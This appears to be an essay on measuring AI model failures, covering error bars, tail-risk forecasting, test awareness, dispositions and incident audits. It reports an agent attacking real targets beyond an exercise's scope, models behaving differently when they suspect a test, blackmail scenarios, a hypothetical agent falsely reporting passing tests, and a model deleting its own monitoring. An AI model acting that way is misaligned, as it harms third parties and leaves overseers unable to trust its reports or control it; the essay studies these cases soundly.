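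This depends on what counts as a paraphrase. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on applying generalizability theory, the branch of psychometrics that separates sources of measurement error, to language models that rate people's writing. It treats a reworded prompt as a different instrument if the rewording changes what is being measured, for instance by adding a criterion. By the same logic, "how do people pick locks?" and "how do I pick my neighbour's lock?" are different questions in a safety test. The tutorial also warns that agreement between runs of one prompt on one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

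According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more questions, wordings and runs shrinks the errors from those sources, but the effects of the temperature setting and the scoring method remain unless the tester varies them too. For example, if a judge model mistakes polite refusals for harmful answers, scoring more transcripts will not remove that error.

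### What an error bar covers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population and estimates the average score over that population. For pass-or-fail scores with one answer per question, the standard error is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), which depends only on the failure rate *m* and the number of prompts *n*. With 100 failures in 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 1.2%. A model whose failures are spread evenly across prompts gets the same error bar as one whose failures are concentrated in some of them, if both have the same failure rate and number of prompts. A narrow error bar is therefore not evidence that failure rates are similar from prompt to prompt.

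If the tester samples each question *K* times, the standard error becomes

√[(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*]

where *B* is the variance between questions and *W* is the average variance between answers to the same question. Ten answers per prompt would cut the even model's standard error from 0.10 to 0.03 points and do nothing for the patchy model's. With an intraclass correlation of 0.95, even unlimited repetition removes only 5% of the variance, and with 0.59 it removes at most 41%.

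For a fixed number of answers, a tester gets the most precise average by asking as many different questions as possible, once each, but learns the least about any single input. A tester who wants to know about both the average and individual inputs has to divide the answers between new questions and repeats.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy. At temperature zero a model always chooses its most probable token. Suppose that, across a set of true-or-false questions, the chance of a correct answer is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. In a safety test, temperature zero could hide the failures altogether, because a model that refuses each request 99% of the time would probably refuse every time.

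Error bars are too narrow if testers treat related questions as independent. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the covariance between questions in the same group to the usual variance. If every group has *g* questions whose scores correlate at ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*g* − 1)ρ. The mathematics test MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05, so its 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

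Clustering corrects the estimate of uncertainty about the average, but it does not show which groups fail. A tester who has labelled the groups should therefore also report each group's failure rate.

### Failure probabilities that testers have measured

In real models, the spread of failures across inputs falls somewhere between even and patchy. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. For each request, they compared one answer at temperature zero with 10,000 sampled answers.

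| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most requests to Llama-3.1-8B, then, *p*(*x*) was small but not zero. But the second column is very sensitive to scoring errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would produce a "harmful" answer for 63% of requests. However, if the judge made mistakes equally often on every model's answers, the low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that false alarms could account for at most about 18% of requests to any model.

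Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They add a steering vector that makes harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 normally and 1 in 10 with steering. It will appear about 50 times among 500 samples from the steered model, each time with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. An ordinary sample of 500 would probably have contained no harmful answers. On their benchmarks, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights.

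Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to disguise it. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's failure probability was about 1 in 8 million for the original text and 28% for the worst rewording. The worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but rewording often shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude. A developer could measure *p*(*x*) precisely for one text and still badly misjudge it for another text with the same meaning.

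Testers can rarely run a long AI agent task many times, but one serious incident provides an example of repeated runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the probability of failure in this situation was somewhere between 11% and 35%. A single run would probably have missed the problem, since 79% of the runs did not show it.

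### Forecasting the worst inputs

A released model receives far more inputs than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test, in which the model may not fail even once, to try to predict the highest *p*(*x*) among many future inputs. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and assume that at high scores the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above ψ falls linearly with ψ. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

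Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs divides −log *p* for the worst input by the same factor. In an invented example, the worst of 100 inputs fails with probability 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10<sup>−4</sup>, so the factor is 1.5. The forecast is then 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 inputs and 10<sup>−1.78</sup>, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

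Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, while a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores forecast too low 72% of the time. These results mostly concern the probability that a model produces one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability that it gives any harmful answer.

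Angell and colleagues estimated *p*(*x*) for harmful answers in general instead of for the fixed sentence. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. If they split the individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every question had wordings in both parts. In that case, the test shows that the forecasts work for new wordings of the same questions, which is easier than forecasting for new questions.

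Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a setting where the method fails. They used real user prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

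They trace such errors to the assumptions that the tail continues in a straight line and that the test includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion user requests will contain about a hundred. A forecast from that test then describes the tail of the ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues used the same model and instruction to generate all their requests about a given substance, so their inputs may have been unusually alike. Real traffic is more mixed, which could explain part of the difference between the two results.

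Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting method cannot solve this if scores on common inputs carry no information about rare ones. They propose training the model until its worst failures can be predicted from its milder ones. A version of this training that changed the model very little reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. Such training makes inference from averages safer by making the inputs more alike, which psychologists can't do with their subjects.

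### Averages that mix conditions

Tests of AI agents often combine situations in which the same model behaves very differently. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) produced 1,249 variations of 157 recorded agent tasks, cut each variation off at a moment when the next action mattered for safety, and had 20 models continue. In some variations the agent could do what the user asked without causing harm, while in others it had to warn, ask, refuse or suggest something else.

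| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

The gap appeared in all 20 models and remained when Shang and colleagues accounted for the dependence between variations of the same task. Because of this gap, the overall rate depends heavily on how many of the situations lack a safe way. If a model acts unsafely in 6% of situations with a safe way and 30% of those without, its overall rate is 18% when half of the situations lack a safe way, but 8.4% when only a tenth do. A company could work out the rate for its own traffic from the two separate rates, but not from the 18% alone.

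Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When they removed any chance for a person to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 cases that had been safe became unsafe. In one case, models had not shared customers' personal data outside the company, but did so once the user had approved it in advance and become unavailable. Some of these reversals would have happened if the scenarios had been rerun unchanged, because the count includes only cases that began with a safe answer. The judges' verdicts also differed from the human labels on about a fifth of the actions in a validation sample. But increasing the number of people or systems affected reversed only 14 of 78 safe cases, so chance and judging errors probably explain less than half of the 45.

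Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026), in *MemRiskBench*, tested how agents handle stored information. They ran five small models on 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks. The models' average scores ranged from 0.775 to 0.885, a fairly narrow spread. These are the numbers of episodes that two of the models passed:

| Risk | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on an outdated fact | 17 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
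| Resolving conflicting facts wrongly | 14 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Leaking information across users or contexts | 1 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Reusing information after its withdrawal | 15 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Breaking an earlier instruction | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| All | 71 of 120 (59%) | 89 of 120 (74%) |

Qwen2.5-1.5B had an average score of 0.775 but passed only 59% of its episodes. The average apparently gives partial credit for each check within an episode, so it hides failures by mixing both risks and checks. The gap between 1 and 24 passes within this model is far too large to be chance. The differences between models are less certain, and none remained statistically significant after Jiang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. A failed leakage episode is also not always a leak, because the default scoring counts a refusal as a failure.

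### Tests that differ from use

A company can reweight a test's results only for conditions that the test included. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire about extraversion, for example, has construct validity only if the people who score high also behave in an extraverted way.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) applies this to tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In one of the paper's invented examples, a tester tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would receive a stream of chat messages, emails and files, with the news of its replacement mixed in with unrelated details such as lunch plans. It would have to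 notice that news by itself, and it could use real tools instead of choosing from a list of answers.

Inferring an agent's behaviour from the questionnaire requires assuming that answers carry over to a model with tools and that behaviour in some situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider the first assumption strong and unsupported, but they accept that their evidence against it is preliminary. In the formula for the failure rate, the questionnaire uses a different *q*(*x*), which may give no weight to the inputs an agent will encounter. Adding more questions of the same type would make the estimate more precise, but it would still estimate the wrong average.

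The investigation of the AISI incident offers some support for them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a questionnaire would have recorded the good answer and missed the attacks.

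### Models that suspect a test

Even a realistic test differs from ordinary use if the model can detect that it is a test. Suppose a model detects signs of a test in 95% of test scenarios and fails in 1% of all the scenarios. If detection makes no difference, it also fails in 1% of the scenarios where it detects no signs of a test. If it fails only in those scenarios, its failure rate there is 0.01/0.05, or 20%, even though the overall average is still 1%.

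Looking only at the unsuspecting cases would leave little data. About 50 of every 1,000 tests would qualify, and even if the model passed all 50, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Those cases may also be unusual in other ways, since something about them failed to arouse suspicion.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion changed behavior, using tools that read the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum post by the user cheema, notes that 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, scored high enough to indicate that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse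 as a result, or by how much. To find out, a tester could run each scenario with and without the features that reveal it as a test and compare the failure rates, much as researchers do when they patch one component of a network.

Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. In the AISI incident and the later simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. In the original incident, they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model willing to attack people it believes are simulated will harm real people whenever it is mistaken.

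### What the population rate is good for

For a regulator or developer deciding about all traffic at once, the average is still the right quantity, as it was for a steering vector. A 1% failure rate means about 10,000 failures per million requests for the even model and the patchy model alike. If *n* requests are independent draws from the reference population, the chance of at least one failure is

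1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

whatever the spread of *p*(*x*), because each new request fails with probability *m*. For this purpose, measuring *p*(*x*) for every prompt would waste money.

The average failure rate can also reveal a danger that a search for bad prompts would miss. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer over many requests can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one. Suppose a model has the same failure rate of one in 100,000 on every prompt. A tester who looked only for prompts that reliably break the model would pass it, but it would produce about 10,000 harmful answers in a billion requests.

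The spread still matters to a regulator in one respect, because it determines whether the failure rate will hold when people's prompts change. Suppose one prompt grows to 5% of all traffic. The even model's failure rate stays at 1%, because it fails equally often on every prompt. If the prompt is one of the 100 on which the patchy model always fails, that model's rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. A regulator who has seen only the 1% rate cannot tell which model is up for approval, but could require the developer to rerun the prompts that failed and report how many fail again.

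## Claims about a model's dispositions

People who read a failure rate often want to conclude something about the model itself, for instance that it is deceptive. In such a claim, the model is the individual and its inputs are the occasions, whereas for failure rates each input was an individual. An average over inputs is therefore like one person's average over many moments. It describes the right individual, but it can still hide how the model's behaviour varies from one input to the next.

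### Three readings of "this model is deceptive"

The claim that a model is deceptive could mean that it deceives in a large share of cases, that it deceives whenever some condition holds, or that it deceives more than other models do. Suppose model A deceives users in 5% of conversations of every kind. Model B deceives users whenever an honest answer would lead to its replacement, which happens in 2% of conversations, and never otherwise.

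| Reading | Model A | Model B | What a tester has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives in a large share of cases | 5% | 2% | The average over inputs that resemble real use |
| Deceives whenever honesty would lead to its replacement | No (5%) | Yes (100%) | The average over inputs of that kind only |
| Deceives more than the other model | Yes, overall | Yes, when its replacement is at stake | Both models on the same inputs |

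An overall average can support the first reading, but it can support the third only for the mix of inputs tested. If conversations about replacement grew from 2% to more than 5% of the total, model B would become the more deceptive model. The overall average provides almost no evidence about the second reading, because very different patterns can produce the same 2%, as they do in the even and the patchy model.

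### What a disposition is

Philosophers have a similar problem with words like "fragile". According to the simple conditional analysis, a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. But a glass inside thick packing is fragile even though it would survive the blow. A concrete block with one weak spot would break if someone hit that spot, yet nobody would call it fragile.

The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 to replace the single conditional with many. On their account, a thing is disposed to do *M* in condition *C* if it would do *M* in a suitable proportion of the possible situations in which *C* holds. How large a proportion is suitable depends on the conversational context. One thing is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the relevant situations.

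A filter that deletes a language model's deceptive answers works like the packing around the glass. Users see no deception, but the model is as disposed to deceive as before, and the deception returns if someone removes the filter. A model that deceives only after one strange string of characters is more like the concrete block. On Manley and Wasserman's account, it would not be deceptive in general, only disposed to deceive after that string. A developer still has to fix it, because an attacker can supply the string every time.

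Manley and Wasserman's account seems to suit evaluations well, because an evaluation estimates a proportion. But someone still has to choose the reference population, which here means deciding which possible situations count as *C*-cases and how much weight to give each kind. Two testers who choose differently can disagree about whether a model is deceptive even if they agree about all of its answers.

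The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda described people's dispositions as profiles of "if-then" patterns. One child might be aggressive when other children tease him but calm when adults scold him, while another child with the same average level of aggression does the opposite. As *Change is Hard* (2026) explains, their theory holds that these patterns are stable even though behaviour differs greatly between situations. For a language model, an if-then profile would list the rate of the behaviour under each condition, which for Model B is 100% under one and 0% under the other.

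Variation between situations therefore does not prove that an individual lacks traits. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that in the psychologist William Fleeson's work, stable differences between people typically accounted for only 20% to 40% of the variance in how they expressed their personality. Most of the rest was variation within the same person. An analysis of Reddit posts, described in *Personas Are Not People* (2026), put the within-person share at about 72% to 74%, including measurement noise.

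Language models can vary just as much, and the relevant condition may be one that testers would not think to record. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) measured how often models abandoned an answer to defer to the user. Several models almost never did so when they had described themselves as independent in a questionnaire earlier in the same session, but did so 75% to 100% of the time when the questionnaire was in a separate session. "Sycophantic unless it has just described itself as independent" is a good description of these models, while "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic" are both poor ones. The results for stereotyping hardly depended on whether the questionnaire was in the same session, so a single average would describe that behaviour reasonably well.

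### Stable differences in word ratings

The best evidence that models differ in more than a general tendency comes from a very simple task. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, how concrete or how masculine a word is. They used 107,083 words and collected five ratings of each word from each model on each scale. They then split every rating into five parts:

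rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" part is what the models' ratings of a word have in common. The "model" part is one model's tendency to give high or low ratings across words. The "model × word" part is how far a model's rating of a particular word differs from what the first three parts predict, and it is the closest thing here to an if-then profile.

On average, agreement about words accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the model-by-word part for 16.9%. General tendencies and noise together accounted for the remaining 51%. The model-by-word share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without a model-by-word effect, the same analysis gave a share of less than 0.033%, so random noise cannot explain the result.

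They also tested whether a model's departures on 13 scales could predict its departures on the remaining one. These predictions were 1.74 to 3.43 times as good as predictions based on other models' departures. This suggests that each model has a coherent pattern of its own, although these ratios do not show how accurate the predictions were.

The study is weaker evidence about character than its title suggests. Each scale had one prompt template, and the five repetitions reused it, so they separate a model's pattern from sampling noise but not from its reaction to that wording. Judging whether "knife" is a masculine word is also very different from being willing to deceive someone. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the patterns persist when words appear in context and whether they predict any other behaviour.

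Their formula is useful for a different reason, because it shows when a ranking of models carries over to a single input. Suppose models' general tendencies and their word-specific departures from them vary equally, both are normally distributed, and there is no noise. For two models and one word picked at random, the model with the higher general tendency gives the higher rating only 75% of the time. When ratings are averaged over 100 words, that model has the higher average 97% of the time.

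The psychologist Seymour Epstein found something similar in people, whose behaviour looks much more consistent across situations when researchers aggregate many observations. Aggregation makes the ranking more reliable, but the chance of correctly predicting which model will rate the next word higher is still 75%. A large benchmark can thus establish that one model is more deceptive than another even when a user can't tell from it which is safer for a particular request.

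### Two studies of attitudes to risk

Two studies from 2026 looked for a stable trait in more realistic decisions, and their results seem to conflict. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models three tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, assigning urgency levels to patients, and dividing money between safer and riskier assets. Each model completed 100 trials per task and rated the danger in each trial from 0 to 100. They then estimated how bold each model's decisions were at each danger rating. This separates a model that underestimates danger from one that recognises it and goes ahead anyway.

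Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, xAI's Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Leaving out Grok 4, Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks (Kendall's *W* of 1.00, where 0 means no agreement). With all six models, the ranks they describe give a *W* of about 0.62.

Leaving out the one exception after seeing the results makes the finding look stronger, but luck is still a poor explanation for the consistency of the other five models. If the orders were random, the chance that any five of the six models would rank in the same order in all three tasks is at most 1 in 2,400. Most of these models therefore seem to have a relative attitude to risk that carries over between tasks. But one of the six does not, and a tester who had seen only the drone task could not have known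 which one.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, used a method from behavioural economics. A model chooses between a gamble, such as an even chance of 20 tokens (units of a made-up currency) or nothing, and a sure amount. The researchers vary the sure amount to find the certainty equivalent, the point at which the model switches. The example gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 means the model is risk-averse. Models that switch between 9 and 10 get a value of 9.50, which is risk-neutral to within one step of the scale.

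These are the results for six of the nine models, depending on who receives the tokens:

| Model | The model itself | Another AI | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |

Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol are practically indistinguishable when they play for themselves, but their values range from 7.76 to 9.50 when they play for a person. The discount that Claude Sonnet 5 accepted to avoid risk grew with the stakes, from 10% when the average value of a dollar gamble was $10 to 24% when it was $10 million. A company that tested this model only with small sums would underestimate its caution with a pension fund.

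Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that a certainty equivalent from a standard list of gambles is not a reliable profile of a model. They instead combined 21 situations, including 13 detailed scenarios on topics such as medicine, farming and an AI's own resources. The situation changed how cautious a model was, in some models by a lot, but no model was clearly risk-averse in some situations and clearly risk-seeking in others.

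The two studies are compatible because Sun and colleagues compared models with one another, while Mikaelson and colleagues mostly compared each model with itself. Suppose three models score 2, 3 and 4 for boldness in one task and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in another. Their order stays the same, but even the boldest model is more cautious in the second task than the most cautious model was in the first. Sun and colleagues found such variation themselves, since the level of danger at which a model became cautious differed between tasks. The studies also tested different models, so neither is a direct check on the other's results.

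Even so, Mikaelson and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the ranking of models is stable. On dollar gambles without any story, GLM-5.2 was the most cautious of the eight models with usable results, and Opus 5 was only mildly risk-averse. Across all 21 situations, Opus 5 was far more risk-averse than the other leading models. Most of its extra caution came from scenarios about its own autonomy, influence, energy and computing power. In one run, it chose a guaranteed 14 independent decisions per 100 over an even gamble between 80 and 10. "Opus 5 is risk-averse" is true on average over these situations, but "Opus 5 avoids gambling for more power or resources" would better predict what it will do next.

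A model's response can depend on a condition that is irrelevant to the decision, such as the order in which the options are described. Mikaelson and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 from their analysis because it refused so many questions. On the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was described first and 1% of the time when the sure option was. Its average refusal rate of 45% is far from the rate for either order.

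### A trait or a rule

A model can behave consistently without having a stable personality. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models were generally more consistent and closer to risk-neutral. They suggest that these models increasingly calculate which option is worth more on average and choose it. A calculation gives the same answer however someone words the question, so it would look like a stable trait.

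Older models could also calculate expected value. In most of them, at least 93% of the answers that didn't choose the option with the highest expected value still stated an expected value, usually the right one. The models then chose another option because of details in the story. So the change seems to be more in how strictly models follow the expected-value rule than in whether they can apply it.

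This matters for untested inputs, because a rule carries over only to situations where the model applies it. Mikaelson and colleagues rephrased several scenarios in which models had been risk-averse. When a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, the switching point moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the scenario left open whether to maximise a quantity or be careful with it, it moved by 0.15 to 0.24. They compared only three scenarios of each kind and call their explanation tentative. If it is correct, testers should trust a result more when one rule clearly determines the choice, and test more wordings when several rules compete.

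### One character behind many inputs

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic, is a more ambitious attempt to explain behaviour across inputs. It proposes that a language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to simulate the people and fictional characters in that text. Further training then selects and refines one character, "the Assistant", which answers users. According to the theory, the Assistant's traits are a key determinant of what the AI system does. This moves the unit of analysis again, from the network to a character it simulates.

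Much of the evidence comes from surprising effects of training. When developers train a model to write insecure code without being asked for it, the model may also start to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that training raises the weight of whatever kind of character would have written such code. An invented calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose that 1% of the possible characters are malicious, and that malicious characters slip in insecure code half of the time, while the others do so 1% of the time by mistake. The probability that a character who wrote insecure code is malicious is then

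(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

If the user had asked for insecure code and both kinds of character were equally likely to write it, the probability would stay at 1%. This fits the finding that adding such a request to the training prompts largely prevents the broader harm.

If the theory is right, testers can generalise from a few well-chosen inputs to many untested ones, because each answer is evidence about the character that will respond to those too. Marks and colleagues, for example, would expect an Assistant that prefers not to answer harmful requests to also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. By the same reasoning, one clear and unprovoked lie in 1,000 tests would be more worrying than a rate of 0.1% suggests, because an honest character would hardly ever tell one.

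The theory allows the model to behave differently in different situations, because a character can have an if-then profile. Opus 5's choices seem to fit such a profile. An AI that values human oversight would turn down a gamble for more autonomy without being especially careful with tokens. In its answer to the autonomy scenario, Opus 5 wrote that "oversight isn't a cost imposed on me". But Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not give the real reasons for a choice. It is also easy to find a character that fits after seeing the results, so predicting the pattern in advance would be a stronger test.

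Some behaviour is hard to attribute to any character. Meaningless strings of symbols can make a model comply with harmful requests, and models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues treat such cases as failures of the network to portray the Assistant properly, and compare the effect of the strings to getting a story's author drunk. That may be correct, but it limits the theory, because knowing the character does not help predict behaviour on inputs where the portrayal fails.

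The character may also change during use. Marks and colleagues cite research in which emotional conversations moved a model's activations away from the region associated with the Assistant, and the model behaved less like the Assistant. Tests with only short, businesslike questions would miss this.

They also leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On another, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as a means to them. If so, good behaviour in tests would reveal little about what the system would do when playing the Assistant no longer served those goals.

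### Why internal findings need many contexts

Calling a model deceptive usually implies that it says something it believes to be false, so the claim requires evidence of what the model believes. The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods for looking inside a model cannot supply this evidence on their own.

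To find beliefs in a model, researchers typically look for an internal representation that is usually accurate, fits with other representations, appears across subjects and influences the output. Friedman and Duede object that a different mental state, acceptance, could pass the same tests. To accept something is to treat it as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence during a trial without believing it. Like belief, acceptance influences what one says and has to be fairly coherent.

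Beliefs respond to evidence and should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance can change with the stakes. If a probe separates true statements from false ones in a single setting, an auditor therefore cannot tell from that result whether it detects belief or acceptance.

Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body at once. They did not realise that prey produces much more local signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

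The argument is convincing against anyone who infers a general disposition from activations recorded in one context. It is less convincing as a case for putting behaviour first, because most of the benefit comes from varying the context, and an auditor could also do that with a probe by comparing its results under high and low stakes. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes are fine-grained enough, and say that designing suitable data would be a research task of its own. Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a truth direction can reverse during a conversation is a partial example of probing across contexts, since isolated questions would not have revealed it.

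Behavioural tests have their own weakness, since a model may act differently when it detects a test. Friedman and Duede acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

They list four ways to vary the context: change the model's weights or standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available to the model, or the earlier conversation. New weights arguably make a different individual, but the other changes do not. If an auditor considers two settings each for instructions, prompts, tools and history, there are 16 combinations. Changing one thing at a time from a starting point covers only five, and would miss a model that deceives only when it has both access to email and a long history with the user. The persona selection model would let the auditor predict behaviour in the other 11 from the character seen in the first five. On Friedman and Duede's view, the auditor would have to test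 at least some of those 11 before calling the model honest.

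## How to audit single cases and combine the results

When an agent misbehaves once, an auditor has a single transcript and usually several possible explanations. In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to repair a program, run its 42 tests and report the results before a meeting in ten minutes. The testing software crashes, and the agent reports that all 42 tests passed. It may have mistaken the crash for a success, or made up the result knowing it had none.

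*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* discusses a model that deletes code monitoring its actions. The developer needs to know whether the model was confused or meant to escape oversight. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused model, but a model that meant to escape oversight will get around it. *Model Incrimination* studies such investigations in six simulated settings and begins each investigation by listing possible causes.

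### Rerunning and editing the case

To hold the input constant, the auditor first saves everything the agent had received and written before the false report, along with the model version and settings. The auditor also needs a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, such as "Does the report state a test result that the agent never obtained?"

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes CHIVE, a pipeline that already automates much of this work. A Claude Opus agent edits another model's prompt and counts how often the behaviour recurs. According to Anthropic, the procedure uses 30 responses per prompt, followed by 5 to 15 experiments. The thorough version tests rival explanations as well as the favoured one. Separate judges then check that the yes-or-no question is fair, that each edit changed only what the agent said it changed, and that the experiments isolate the claimed cause.

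For the false report, such a series might give these invented results:

| Version of the case | False reports in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Same request in other words | 19 |
| Clearer crash message | 17 |
| Deadline removed | 5 |
| Deadline replaced by an irrelevant sentence of equal length | 6 |
| Added line: "An incomplete report is fine" | 4 |

The 18 does not include the original run, because the auditor picked that case for its bad outcome. The true rate for this input is probably between 41% and 77%. If the agent had misread the crash, a clearer message should have helped, but it made no visible difference. Removing the deadline did make a difference, and the test with the irrelevant sentence shows that the shorter text was not the reason.

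Batches this small can differ sizeably by chance. If an edit has no effect and the rate is 60%, two batches of 30 will differ by more than seven runs about 5% of the time. An auditor who tries twelve ineffective edits would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons were independent. The auditor should therefore repeat the decisive comparison with new runs.

The agent's written reasoning may also mention the deadline, but that does not prove the deadline mattered. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a given sentence changed the outcome by keeping the first part of a model's reasoning and resampling everything after it. In scenarios where models blackmailed someone, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision to blackmail. Inserting sentences written by the researchers had small and unstable effects, so the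 paper recommends having the model generate many continuations and selecting those with the desired property.

### Single-case designs in medicine and education

N-of-1 trials resemble this series of edits. The patient switches repeatedly between treatments, ideally in random order, and the researchers estimate the average effect over that patient's treatment periods. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* describes a trial in which two researchers tested sleep deprivation on themselves over eight three-day periods. In the sleep-deprivation periods, they slept at most four hours on the first night and then had two nights to recover, so that the effect could wear off before the next period.

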